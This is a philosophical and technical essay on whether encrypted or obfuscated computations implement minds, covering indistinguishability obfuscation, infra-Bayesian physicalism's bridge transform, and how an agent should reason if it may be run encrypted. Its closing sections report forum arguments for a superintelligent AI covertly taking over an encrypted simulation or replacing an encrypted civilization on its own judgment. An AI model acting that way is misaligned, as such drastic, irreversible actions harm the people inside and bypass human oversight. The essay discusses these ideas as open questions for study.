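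This machine fails Schiller's swapping test because the swap changes its output. It only partly meets Chalmers's counterfactual requirement. The encrypted evaluation makes the right transition from any valid ciphertext, however it reached that ciphertext, but the whole machine gives the right output only if the entire record is consistent. We could say that the evaluation implements the source circuit and the small program is a separate device that reads the result. This seems fair, because the sorting is complete before the small program does anything, but it requires us to choose where the relevant system ends.

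To tell whether a machine implements its source, we have to know which obfuscator was used, not just that someone used iO. Brakerski, Döttling and colleagues, in *Candidate iO From Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, build iO from a kind of homomorphic encryption that splits decryption into two steps. The secret key first produces a hint that is shorter than the encrypted message, and the hint is then enough to decrypt that message. The obfuscated program can therefore contain hints without containing the whole key. A rule that lets the map use whatever is stored in the machine could give a different answer for this design than for one that contains the key.

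### What anyone can build so far

Garg and colleagues' method for the small program relied on a new mathematical assumption. Many other proposals followed, and Jain and colleagues describe most of them as either conjectures without a simple assumption behind them or proofs from assumptions invented for the purpose. Researchers broke many of these schemes, which led to rounds of repairs and new attacks. Programmers working without such theory have done no better. In a 2021 contest for practical methods of hiding a program's workings, attackers broke all 97 entries before the contest ended.

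Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction that rests on four assumptions cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. They later reduced the number to three:

- It is hard to solve a large system of linear equations over a prime field when a small fraction of the equations contain random errors.
- Some functions stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
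- In certain groups built from elliptic curves, it is hard to recognize a particular relation among the exponents of several given elements.

The proof assumes that these problems are somewhat harder than the usual definitions of security require. Nobody has proved any of the assumptions, and a quantum computer would break the construction because it uses elliptic-curve groups. *Factoring and Pairings are not Necessary for iO* (Brakerski, Döttling and colleagues, 2020) avoids those groups and bases iO on learning with errors, which may resist quantum computers, but it needs a stronger form of the circular-security assumption behind bootstrapping.

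According to Jain, Jin and colleagues, in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, theorists can now obfuscate a Turing machine so that the size of the obfuscated program grows with the size of the input but not with the running time. Earlier work removed the dependence on input size too, for pairs of programs that a certain weak system of arithmetic can prove equivalent.

In practice, iO is far behind homomorphic encryption, which can already run language models with billions of parameters. The construction from three assumptions first builds functional encryption, in which a special key reveals f(x) from an encryption of x and nothing else about x, and then converts this into iO through a complex process. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removes the overhead of that conversion by using products of matrices, but decryption in the functional encryption scheme still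 takes the most computation. It is part of Machina iO, a project of the Ethereum Foundation's PSE group, and depends on newer assumptions related to learning with errors.

Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about an interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If the circuit has four input bits and one output bit, a complete table of its function has 16 entries and fits in two bytes, so the obfuscated file is 25 billion times larger. The table is a perfect indistinguishability obfuscation, because every circuit for the function produces the same table. Obfuscating a circuit this way erases the source, and a machine using the table would look up its answers regardless of the method the author started with.

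The table becomes impractical as the input grows. The 2026 roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO* scheduled the obfuscation of programs with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter and described this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". A circuit that sorts four 16-bit numbers has 64 input bits.

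## What infra-Bayesian physicalism says about an encrypted agent

Most criteria for implementation suit an outsider who inspects a machine to find out which program it runs. In infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), the agent instead knows its own source code, has beliefs about physics, and must work out whether anything in the physical world runs that code. Kosoy, who developed the theory with Appel, applied it in 2022 to Gottesman's scenario of Alice and the encrypted emails and concluded that Alice should expect to experience nothing.

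### An agent that has to find itself

The standard mathematical model of an ideal agent takes the agent's existence for granted. The agent receives observations and chooses actions, and everything else is its environment. Physical theories, however, describe particles and fields rather than observations. To predict what it will see through a camera, the agent needs a "bridge rule" that identifies the camera's atoms and converts their states into pixels.

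Kosoy and Appel object that this makes absurd theories look simple. One such theory is that a basic constant of physics will double if every pixel in the agent's camera goes black. An agent that describes the world in pixels can add this exception to its physics in a few words. The same law would be extremely complicated to state in terms of particles, because a camera is a complicated object with no special place in physics.

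An IBP agent has no bridge rule. It treats itself as one program, G, among many. G takes a history h of actions and observations and returns the agent's next action. To find out whether it exists in a universe and has lived through h, the agent must determine whether that universe runs G on h and on each prefix of h. It therefore needs a general method for determining which programs are running, given a description of physics.

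### Program outputs, physical states and sets of probabilities

The method starts with a finite list of programs. Γ is the set of all conceivable combinations of their outputs, including mathematically wrong ones. For two programs that each output one bit, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one member is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs may not know which.

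Φ is the set of physical states that a theory of physics allows. A state can be the entire history of a universe. Different theories can use different sets, with states made of atoms in one theory and quantum fields in another.

A hypothesis, Θ, covers both at once. An ordinary Bayesian would use a single probability distribution over pairs (y, x), where y is a member of Γ and x a member of Φ. In IBP, a hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent doesn't consider any of them likelier than the others. It judges each plan by whichever distribution in the set makes the plan turn out worst. Economists call this kind of uncertainty, where one has no odds to go on, Knightian. (The set must also be closed and convex, and it includes partial distributions, whose weights add up to less than one. Reducing the weights of any member gives another member.)

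For example, suppose a lamp is on if program P outputs 1 and off if P outputs 0, and program Q has nothing to do with the lamp. The agent knows this but assigns no probabilities to either program's output. The agent's hypothesis then contains every probability distribution over the pairs (00, off), (01, off), (10, on) and (11, on), where the first digit is P's output and the second is Q's.

### The bridge transform

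The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, a set α of all the members of Γ, or ways the programs could have turned out, that are compatible with the physical facts. If every member of α agrees on a program's output, the physical facts fix that output, and the program counts as running. If they disagree, the physical facts leave the output at least partly open.

The definition concerns assignments of weight to triples (y, α, x), with a total weight of at most one. Such an assignment, θ, belongs to the bridge transform Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

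- θ gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
- For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s × id) θ belongs to Θ.

The operations in the second condition apply from right to left. First, s × id replaces y with s(y) in every triple and leaves α and x unchanged. Then χ deletes any triple whose new y is not in α. Finally, pr drops α, which leaves weights on pairs that we can compare with the hypothesis. So the hypothesis must still permit the result when we change the programs' outputs to any others that α allows.

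Suppose the lamp is on and both programs in fact output 1. The table shows what happens with several choices of α.

| α | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {11} | Both programs run | Passes |
| {10, 11} | P runs, Q doesn't | Passes |
| {01, 11} | Q runs, P doesn't | Fails: 01 would turn the lamp off |
| {00, 11} | Physics fixes only that the outputs are equal | Fails: 00 would turn the lamp off |
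| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Neither program runs | Fails: 00 and 01 would turn the lamp off |

P therefore definitely runs. Q may or may not run, because both {11} and {10, 11} pass. The bridge transform can show that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the physics could always reveal something that depends on Q, such as a second lamp.

They also prove a formula for cases that involve chance. Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1, and let φ(0) and φ(1) be the distributions over physical states that follow from each output. The greatest weight that the bridge transform allows for the program not running is

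1 − d(φ(0), φ(1)).

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. If the lamp comes on with probability 0.9 when the output is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0, d is 0.6, so the possibility that the program is not running can have a weight of up to 0.4.

### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

Kosoy remarks that the bridge transform degenerates with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, because more or less every program then counts as running. To see why, we can drop P and the lamp and give Q even odds of outputting 0 or 1. We express the claim that Q isn't running by putting a weight of ½ on output 0 and ½ on output 1, each with α = {0, 1}. Now let s change every output to 1. All the weight is then on 1, but the hypothesis gives 1 a probability of only ½, so the claim fails.

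Among assignments with a total weight of one, only those in which α contains just the actual output pass. Q then counts as running, although nothing physical depends on it. (A partial assignment with a total weight of ½ can still leave Q open.) With Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis includes a distribution that puts all its weight on 1, and the claim passes.

Certainty has a similar effect. An agent that is sure that 2 + 2 is 4 can't consistently put any other answer in α, so it counts every universe as running 2 + 2. Whether a universe counts as running a computation therefore depends partly on what the agent already knows.

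Running a program in this sense is also a looser relation than implementation, because it depends on the program's output and not on the steps that lead to it. If someone lays out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, the computation of 7 × 9 counts as running. For an agent who knows that the bubble and merge circuits both sort correctly, either both run or neither does, because their outputs can't differ. Replaying a recording of the counter can also qualify as running it, if the agent believes that the recorded numbers would have been different had the counter's outputs been different. We can ask about the steps by listing each intermediate state as the output of a separate program, but even then the bridge transform doesn't require the machine to produce each state from the previous one.

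### Kosoy's argument about Alice

Kosoy made her argument in the comments on Aaronson's 2022 piece. It has five steps:

1. Alice experiences something, X, if and only if the universe runs the program "Alice" with X as its input.
2. The universe runs a program if and only if its physical history would be different had the program's output been different.
3. Alice's own model of the world determines what would have been different. The model combines what she knows about physics with what she knows about mathematics. If she knows Maxwell's equations, for example, it ties a program that simulates them to the behavior of the actual electromagnetic field.
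4. Under homomorphic encryption, Alice can't predict how her possible outputs relate to the states of the computer that simulates her. In her model, those states are "more or less random".
5. She should therefore not expect to experience anything inside the encryption, unless perhaps she knows the secret key or has enough computing power in her own mind to find it by brute force.

The encrypted case has the same structure as the lamp example. Let P be the computer's arithmetic on ciphertexts, let Q be Alice's program in plaintext, and replace the lamp with the computer's memory, which depends on P. If Alice doesn't know how P's output relates to Q's, she has to allow all four combinations. The set {10, 11} then passes, which leaves the output of her own program undetermined. With the key, she could work out which outputs go together. If they were always equal, she could rule out 01 and 10,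 leaving only {11}, and her program would count as running.

This is an informal sketch, as Kosoy says. She predicts that a proof can be found, writing that "it should be possible to show rigorously" that Alice has no experiences. The first step is an assumption about consciousness, but someone who rejects it can still use the other four steps as an argument about whether the computer runs Alice's program.

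### An agent with unlimited computing power

The ciphertexts depend on Alice's output, since a ciphertext and its public keys together determine the plaintext. The distributions over public keys and ciphertexts when Alice outputs 0 and 1, φ(0) and φ(1), therefore don't overlap. Their total variation distance is 1, so the bridge transform allows no weight on her program not running.

Semantic security doesn't change this, because it concerns only efficient tests, whereas total variation distance covers every test, however slow. An agent with unlimited computing power would therefore conclude that the computer runs Alice. So would anyone who applied the published definition to an exact description of the encryption scheme, even if they couldn't decrypt anything.

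Kosoy's conclusion therefore needs a limit on how much Alice can compute, which the definition doesn't contain. One could replace the total variation distance with the success of the best test Alice could carry out. For a secure scheme that number is close to zero, so the possibility that her program isn't running could have a weight of almost one. Kosoy and Appel leave agents with limited computing power for future work, and note that this may require finding out how hard the bridge transform is to compute.

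That change would bring the theory close to the criterion that someone, in this case Alice, must be able to find the implementation map efficiently. The theory would then share that criterion's awkward consequence that a newly published way to break the scheme could change Alice's mind about whether the computer had been running her.

### A key that Alice has never seen

Limiting Alice's computing power may still not be enough, because a hypothesis in IBP describes the whole physical universe, and the universe may contain the key.

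Suppose Alice's program outputs one bit. The computer stores the XOR of this bit with a key bit, which the owner chose by tossing a fair coin and wrote on a card. The table compares three hypotheses. In the last row, each pair gives the stored bit and then the bit on the card.

| What Alice's hypothesis covers | State if her output is 0 | State if her output is 1 | Does her program run? |
|---|---|---|---|
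| The stored bit, with the key known to be 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| The stored bit, with the key unknown | 0 or 1, at even odds | 0 or 1, at even odds | It need not |
| The stored bit and the card, with the key unknown | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | Yes |

The middle row matches Kosoy's argument. The stored bit has the same distribution whatever Alice outputs, so the total variation distance is 0. In the last row, Alice doesn't know the key either, but she knows that the stored bit will match the card if her output is 0 and differ from it if her output is 1. No state is possible under both outputs, so her program runs.

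The same reasoning works for the toy scheme. Alice may not know the number on the owner's card, but she can be sure that dividing the ciphertext by that number will leave an odd remainder if and only if her output is 1. She only needs to know how the scheme works, and she doesn't have to do any difficult computation. Kosoy's exception for an Alice who knows the key therefore seems too narrow. It should be enough for her to know that the key exists somewhere in the physical world.

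The key's location also shouldn't matter, because a card in another galaxy is as much a part of the universe as a card beside the server. If the states in Φ are entire histories, burning the card makes no difference either, because the history still includes the card before it burned. Kosoy's verdict would then hold only if no key was ever written down or stored anywhere, as in the case Taylor mentions, where the starting ciphertexts arise by chance.

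Kosoy could reply that the physical state should cover less than this. In a second comment, she says she suspects that people who fall into black holes have no experiences there, though a precise analysis would first require expressing the physics in IBP. She guesses that the physical history should include only what observers could measure at the outer boundary of the universe. Since working out the inside of a black hole from those measurements is infeasible, programs in there would count as not running. This restriction has some motivation in a theory where the boundary completely describes the physics, but it is harder to justify leaving out a card on a shelf.

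Whether Alice's program runs also depends on how she organizes her uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel apply the bridge transform to each of an agent's hypotheses separately and then average the results. If Alice treats "the key is 0" and "the key is 1" as two hypotheses, her program runs under both, so it runs. If she treats the key as a random element within a single hypothesis that leaves out the card, her program need not run. Kosoy and Appel note that mixing hypotheses can lose information in this way, and their example amounts to a bit encrypted under an unknown one-bit key. With a 128-bit key, Alice couldn't go through all the hypotheses one by one, which is perhaps the best reason for her to put the uncertainty inside a single hypothesis. But that reason again relies on a limit to her computing power, which the formal theory doesn't yet include.

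### When the owner decrypts the answer

Suppose the computer runs Alice in March, and the owner has promised to decrypt her one-bit answer in December and turn on a lamp if it is 1. Alice can't read the ciphertexts, but she can predict that the lamp will be on if and only if her output is 1. The universe therefore runs her program, by Kosoy's second step. This holds even if the answer is 0 and the owner does nothing, because the lamp staying off depends on her output just as much.

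Whether the universe runs Alice in March therefore depends on what the owner does in December. As an account of implementation, this is open to the same objection as the idea that Resch's final decryption was necessary. It is less strange as an answer to an IBP agent's question about whether its own choices affect the world. If nobody will ever read Alice's answer, she can't affect anything she is able to predict.

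How much the owner decrypts also matters. Kosoy and Appel count a history as real for an agent only if the physical facts fix all of the agent's earlier actions in that history. Suppose Alice writes ten replies and the owner decrypts only the tenth. If she could have reached the same tenth reply after a different first one, and nothing else in her model reveals the first, her first action remains open. None of the later histories count as real, so from the lamp we can infer that the universe computed a certain bit, but not that Alice lived through the ten exchanges. To establish that, the owner would have to decrypt enough to fix all ten replies.

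### Where Kosoy and Taylor part ways

The owner and Alice can apply the same theory to the same computer and get different results. The owner knows the key, so her hypothesis links the ciphertexts to Alice's output, and under that hypothesis Alice's program runs. Alice's hypothesis, as Kosoy describes it, lacks this link. The two results don't contradict each other in the original version of IBP, because Alice concludes only that her program need not be running.

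Kosoy and Appel consider whether there is an objective fact about which programs run. The answer seems to depend on the agent, because anything an agent is certain of counts as physically fixed. But when an agent learns a fact, its brain or memory physically records it, and another agent who knows this should agree that the fact is now part of the physical world. If Alice knows that the owner has worked out how the ciphertexts relate to her outputs, she should take account of the owner's brain as well as the server. She and the owner might then agree, for much the same reason that the card mattered. Kosoy and Appel leave it as an open problem to prove that physicalist agents will agree in general.

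Taylor and Kosoy disagree mainly about whether the physical state of the universe alone determines which minds exist. Taylor assumes that it does, whatever anyone knows about that state. Kosoy's third step makes the answer depend on an agent's model as well as on the physical facts. They also differ about locality. Taylor doubts that a mind could depend on a distant key it cannot observe, whereas IBP takes the history of the whole universe into account.

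Kosoy has an answer to Taylor's complaint about getting something from nothing. In IBP, when Taylor's imagined company decrypts its emulations' work and uses it, the physical history depends on what the emulations produced, so at least that output counts as computed. The company can't get the emulations' complete sequence of thoughts and also say that nothing ran. The drawback is that whether something counts as computed then depends on later events.

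If we let Φ include every key that has ever existed, the two disagree much less. In the cases from Taylor's argument, Alice's program then runs whether the card is beside the server, a light-year away or burned. This seems the better way to apply IBP to implementation, since it uses the theory's own definition and makes the result depend much less on what Alice knows.

### The 2025 revision

The original bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, and an IBP agent plans for the worst case. If the agent wanted some program not to run, it would always have to plan as if that program were running, whatever the evidence. Kosoy and Appel therefore required that, by the agent's preferences, running more programs never makes things worse. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad,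 even if the copy is in pain. They called this odd and weren't sure what to make of it.

In 2025, Marcus Ogren presented a revised theory, with mathematics by Kosoy, that removes the restriction. It replaces the original bridge transform with a "conservative" one, which starts only from assignments whose sets α are as large as possible. In the lamp example, this keeps {10, 11} and rules out {11}. The agent now concludes that Q isn't running, whereas before it could conclude only that Q need not be running.

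Ogren doesn't discuss encryption, but we can apply the revision to the one-bit example. When Alice's hypothesis covers only the stored bit and the key is a fair coin toss, the result changes from "her program need not run" to "her program does not run". This is closer to Kosoy's 2022 claim that Alice has no experiences inside the encryption. In the other two rows of the table, where Alice knows the key or her hypothesis includes the card, the only possible α contains just her actual output, so her program still runs. The revision therefore strengthens Kosoy's verdict where it already applied, but it doesn't add the limit on computing power that the verdict needs or settle what belongs in the physical state.

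The conservative version also makes the disagreement between Alice and the owner worse. In the original theory, learning more can only rule out possibilities. When Alice learns the key, she rules out the possibility that her program isn't running and keeps the possibility that it is, which she had never ruled out. Ogren points out that the conservative version lacks this property. His example has a single physical state and a computation with two possible results. An agent with no information about the result concludes that physics has no connection to the computation, while an agent who is sure of the result concludes that the universe runs it. Similarly, without the key Alice would be certain that the computer wasn't running her program, and after finding the key she would be certain that it had been all along.

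## How an agent should reason if it may be run encrypted

Kosoy's Alice knows that the computer running her is encrypted, but an agent could also be unsure whether its computer is. Suppose the operators of an artificial agent truthfully tell it that they are running two copies of it, one unencrypted and one under homomorphic encryption. Both copies receive the same inputs and go through the same steps. Every key is generated from a 128-bit seed that only a distant key-holder has. What probability should the agent assign to being the encrypted copy? Neither Kosoy nor Taylor discusses this case, but their views and the others described so far imply very different answers.

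| Rule | Probability of being the encrypted copy | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each run | 1/2 | Both machines implement the agent, and each run counts once |
| Weight by the length of the map | About 2⁻¹²⁸, or 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | Both machines implement the agent, but each extra bit in the map halves a run's weight |
| Kosoy's argument from IBP | 0 | Nothing in the agent's model of physics links the ciphertexts to its own output |

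The first rule depends on whether we count runs or hours of running. If we counted hours, Al Badawi and colleagues' estimate of a 10,000-fold slowdown would make the agent 99.99% sure that it is encrypted. Counting runs seems more sensible, since the two copies have the same number of thoughts, but that is a further assumption.

The second rule depends on how many bits it takes to write the seed into the implementation map. If the key-holder left the seed on a card within a meter of the server, the map could point to the card using about 12 bits, and the probability would rise to about 1 in 4,000. The agent's belief about where it is would then depend on where someone put a card that neither copy uses.

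The zero in the third row depends on the two copies getting different inputs, so the example has to change. IBP is about which programs run on which inputs, not which machine runs them. With identical inputs, the copy in the clear is enough to make the agent's program run, so under IBP it makes no difference whether the encrypted copy runs it too. Suppose instead that the copy in the clear is about to see a blue lamp and the encrypted copy a red one. By Kosoy's argument, an agent without the key should be certain of seeing blue. But if the agent's model of physics includes the key-holder's card, its program runs on both inputs, and it needs some other rule to assign probabilities to blue and red.

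A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of encrypted civilizations sees such rules as choices of a reference class, the set of observers that "I" could have turned out to be. The commenter thinks no reference class is correct, because each person's perspective is a starting point that reasoning can't explain, and so we can only stipulate whether encrypted minds belong in the class. This view is more convincing about how much weight to give each run than about whether a run implements the algorithm. The first two rules agree on every fact about the two machines and differ only in how much each run counts. Kosoy, however, gives an argument, which could be right or wrong, that the encrypted run doesn't count at all.

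### What to expect and what to do

The agent can often choose well without settling the odds that it is encrypted. Suppose one copy runs in the clear and another runs encrypted, and both are asked for a dinner recipe. The unencrypted copy's reply goes to a user who likes nuts, so a recipe with nuts is worth 6 to her and one without is worth 4. The encrypted copy's reply goes to the key-holder, who is allergic to nuts, so a recipe with nuts is worth 0 to him and one without is worth 5. The agent knows all this but can't tell which copy it is, so both copies will give the same reply, and the agent is in effect choosing a policy for both.

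| What happens to the encrypted reply | Total value with nuts | Total value without nuts |
|---|---|---|
| The key-holder decrypts it and cooks | 6 + 0 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Nobody ever decrypts it | 6 | 4 |

If the key-holder will decrypt the reply, the agent should leave out the nuts, whichever copy it is. If decryption is uncertain, the choice depends on q, the probability that the key-holder decrypts, and not on the probability that the agent is the encrypted copy. Leaving out the nuts is better when 4 + 5q is greater than 6, which means q is above 0.4. The criterion for implementation doesn't matter either, because the key-holder's dinner depends on the encrypted reply decrypting correctly and would be the same if the server produced that reply without implementing the agent.

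An agent that considers only the effects of its own copy may do worse than one that compares policies. If p is its probability of being the encrypted copy and it expects the key-holder to decrypt, it values a recipe with nuts at 6(1 − p) and one without at 4(1 − p) + 5p. With p at 1/2, these values are 3 and 4.5, half the totals in the table, so the agent makes the same choice as it would by comparing policies. With p at 2⁻¹²⁸ or 0, they are 6 and 4, to within a negligible amount. The agent then recommends nuts, and the total is 6 instead of 9. An agent that holds Kosoy's view about what it will experience can therefore still have good reason to consider the key-holder.

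If nobody ever decrypts the reply, it has no effect that anyone outside can read, and the server performs the same operations whichever recipe it produces. The agent should include the nuts, unless it also cares about someone inside the encryption. Suppose a simulated guest with the same allergy eats the meal, and the agent counts a benefit to the guest at a fraction w of its usual value. The totals are 6 with the nuts and 4 + 5w without them, so leaving them out is better if w is above 0.4. The criterion for implementation does matter here, because if the server doesn't implement the guest, there is nobody to benefit.

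### Finding out from inside

Most tests the agent could run on itself would not reveal whether it is encrypted. Any test it runs is part of the program, so by the correctness equation, the encrypted copy's result decrypts to the result an unencrypted copy would get from the same inputs. A clock would reveal the slowdown from encryption only if its reading came from outside, and the operators could send a false one. With an approximate scheme such as CKKS, the agent might notice small errors in its own arithmetic, but these would not prove that it was encrypted, because the operators could also run the approximate version unencrypted.

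A successful test needs an input that the operators can't fake, such as one based on Gottesman's scenario. A friend of the agent writes a secret message and adds a digital signature, a string that only she can produce but anyone can check. She encrypts the signed message under the public key and gives the operators only the ciphertext. On the encrypted server, they can add the ciphertext directly to the agent's memory, as with Alice's emails, and the agent reads the message. The copy in the clear sees only the ciphertext's meaningless digits. An agent that can read the message therefore has strong evidence that it is encrypted. Seeing only digits proves little, because the operators could encrypt the digits again before passing them on.

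What the agent should conclude from the message depends on the probability it first gave to being the encrypted copy. Suppose there is a one in a trillion chance that the operators secretly have the key and passed the decrypted message to the copy in the clear. If the agent first thought it was equally likely to be either copy, then after reading the message it should conclude that it is encrypted, at odds of a trillion to one. If it started at 2⁻¹²⁸, it should now put the probability that it is encrypted at about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ and conclude that the operators have the key. If it started at zero, no evidence can change its mind. The encrypted copy would therefore reject the correct explanation of the message. Kosoy could answer that no one exists there to be mistaken, but a key-holder who decrypted the copy's notes would still find a false conclusion in them.

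Taylor raises a similar difficulty. She objects that if we knew encrypted runs were empty, we would also know that we are not in one. She makes the same point about ordinary computers. She doesn't think it likely that we live in a simulation, but finds it "presumptuous" to rule this out using philosophy of mind alone.

It seems harmless for an agent to conclude that it is not a rock from the fact that it is thinking, because a rock never makes that argument. But if the agent argues that it isn't encrypted, an encrypted copy of it would go through the same steps and reach the same answer, so the answer can't be evidence of whether the agent is encrypted.

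The writer whose post prompted the LessWrong discussion has a general rule to this effect, which is to discard an intuition if the fact it concerns could not have caused it. A commenter objects that we only infer causation from data and never observe it, so we can't use it to overrule data. The objection may be fair when we don't know where an intuition came from, but in the example the operators built both machines and can predict that the two copies will reach the same conclusion.

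### Short explanations and fast ones

Taylor also considers what an agent that favors simple explanations would believe about encryption. Such an agent could judge hypotheses by Kolmogorov complexity alone, or it could use a speed prior, which also penalizes programs that take a long time to run. In an exchange with a commenter, Taylor suggests that an agent with a speed prior will tend to believe that reality contains more information than microscopic physics does.

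Her reason is that an encrypted agent can observe its own beliefs, but deriving them from particle positions without the key takes so much computation that the speed prior penalizes it heavily. A hypothesis that reality includes something besides the particles gets a smaller penalty. An agent with unlimited computing power has no such reason to posit anything beyond physics, since it can derive everything else from the particles.

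The extra information could be very small, however, since adding the 128-bit seed to the hypothesis makes the beliefs quick to extract. Whether reality then contains more than physics depends on what we take the seed to describe. The commenter thinks that the link between physics and mental states belongs to an agent's prior beliefs about how it fits into the world, and doesn't see how any one such link could be the correct one. On that view, the seed is part of how the agent locates itself, and nothing needs to be added to physics. Taylor thinks that if we talk about agents' beliefs at all, we can ask how those beliefs depend on reality.

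The argument also applies only to an agent that already has reason to think it is encrypted. Without such evidence, the agent will prefer the hypothesis that it runs in the clear, which is 128 bits shorter. Even the signed message might not be enough, because the chance that the operators guessed the seed at the first attempt is 2⁻¹²⁸, as large as the agent's initial weight for being encrypted, and they could have obtained the key in much likelier ways.

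The commenter expects differences in prior beliefs to matter little in practice, because agents with limited computing power will agree on what is real, much as they agree on the temperature, even though both are "technically subjective". But agreement does little to prevent error in the two-copy case, where both copies would agree that they were running unencrypted.

### Altering a run without reading it

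The signed-message test assumed that the operators hadn't changed the agent's memory, but encryption doesn't prevent them from doing so. Jason Resch, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, asked whether running an uploaded person under encryption would be the ultimate form of privacy or would accidentally turn him into a zombie. A third possibility is that the run stays private but someone tampers with it.

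The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) compares homomorphic encryption to a locked box with built-in gloves, which let anyone handle the contents without seeing them. In the toy scheme, suppose one register holds the agent's answer to a yes-or-no question. The circuit is public, so the operators know which register it is. If it contains 714, they can add 1 to reverse the answer without knowing what it was. They can also replace 714 with 10,103, an encryption of 1, to make the answer "yes". In either case, the key-holder decrypts a valid bit and sees no sign of tampering. The "cryptographic life" proposal, about an AI that alone knows its private key, wrongly assumes that any such change would spoil the encryption.

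A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggests that an outside AI could also make a larger change, replacing the original circuit with a bigger one that contains both the original and an encrypted copy of the AI. The copy could read the simulation's states and rewrite them. Another participant asks how the AI would know what format to use without a manual. The post's author answers that the copy could take over running the simulated world from outside, rather than enter it as an inhabitant, and study it for as long as necessary before changing anything.

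Encryption alone doesn't protect a run from tampering. *Secure homes for digital people* proposes an obfuscated controller that contains a secret key. At each step, the controller takes the person's encrypted state and a new input. It checks that the state has a valid signature, decrypts it, runs the program for one step, then encrypts and signs the new state. If an operator adds 1 to a ciphertext, the signature no longer matches and the controller stops. The operator can't sign the altered state because the key is hidden inside the controller.

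This still doesn't give the person a single, continuous life. The operator can stop the run, copy a signed state, or return to an earlier one. *Secure homes for digital people* describes an attacker who saves a snapshot of someone and tries a billion different inputs on it until one gets the response he wants. Each run is valid, and no program on an ordinary computer can prevent this by itself. The proposed remedy is a small tamper-resistant device that signs each input together with a number and then increases the number by one, so the operator can't get signatures for two different inputs at the same step. The controller accepts an input only if it has the next number in the sequence.

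Without such a device, an agent can't be sure how many runs there are. If the operators replayed the encrypted copy a billion times, an agent that gave each run equal weight should be almost certain that it was in one of the replays. When the agent chooses a reply, the number of replays matters less than what happens to their outputs. If the attacker discards all but one output, the agent should consider which kind of reply he is likely to keep and what he would do with it.

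### Whether to preserve an encrypted civilization

The main question in the LessWrong discussion is what a superintelligent AI should do if it finds a civilization running under encryption with no key available. One commenter would replace the civilization because the same hardware could support far more people unencrypted (about 10,000 times as many, by Al Badawi and colleagues' estimate) and because nobody can check that those inside aren't suffering terribly. The post's author objects that this means killing people who already exist for the sake of people who don't. The author would keep the civilization running up to some reasonable but unspecified amount of wasted computation, and would override its inhabitants' wishes if their suffering were extreme enough.

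The first commenter adds that secrecy is evidence, because a civilization with nothing to hide could publish a proof of what its simulation contains. If the best civilizations did so, those that remained hidden would look worse on average, which would give the next best a reason to publish, and so on until only the most abhorrent stayed hidden. The author replies that this assumes civilizations have similar values and that their inhabitants chose to be encrypted. Also, if someone else encrypted the inhabitants, or if they have lost the key, their silence is not evidence against them, since they can't send out a proof when everything they write comes out as ciphertext.

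Another participant thinks that an adequate theory of experience should let us detect suffering by examining the encrypted machine directly. But anyone who could do this quickly and without the key could distinguish an encrypted happy simulation from an encrypted miserable one, which would break the encryption. So under the usual cryptographic assumptions, the AI couldn't use even a correct theory to learn what it needs to know.

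One commenter would leave encrypted civilizations alone except in a state of war. The commenter imagines that black holes contain universes and that most universes contain more pain than pleasure. If that justified destroying every black hole, anyone outside our universe would be equally justified in destroying us, since they couldn't inspect our lives either. The post's author accepts that we should probably destroy black holes if we can't make sure their contents are ethical.

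If an agent may itself be encrypted, a rule for treating encrypted people may also apply to the agent. In this respect, the black-hole argument resembles the choice of recipe. But in the recipe case, the two copies give the same reply because they run the same program on the same input. An agent that spares an encrypted civilization can't be sure that whoever is running the agent will reason the same way.
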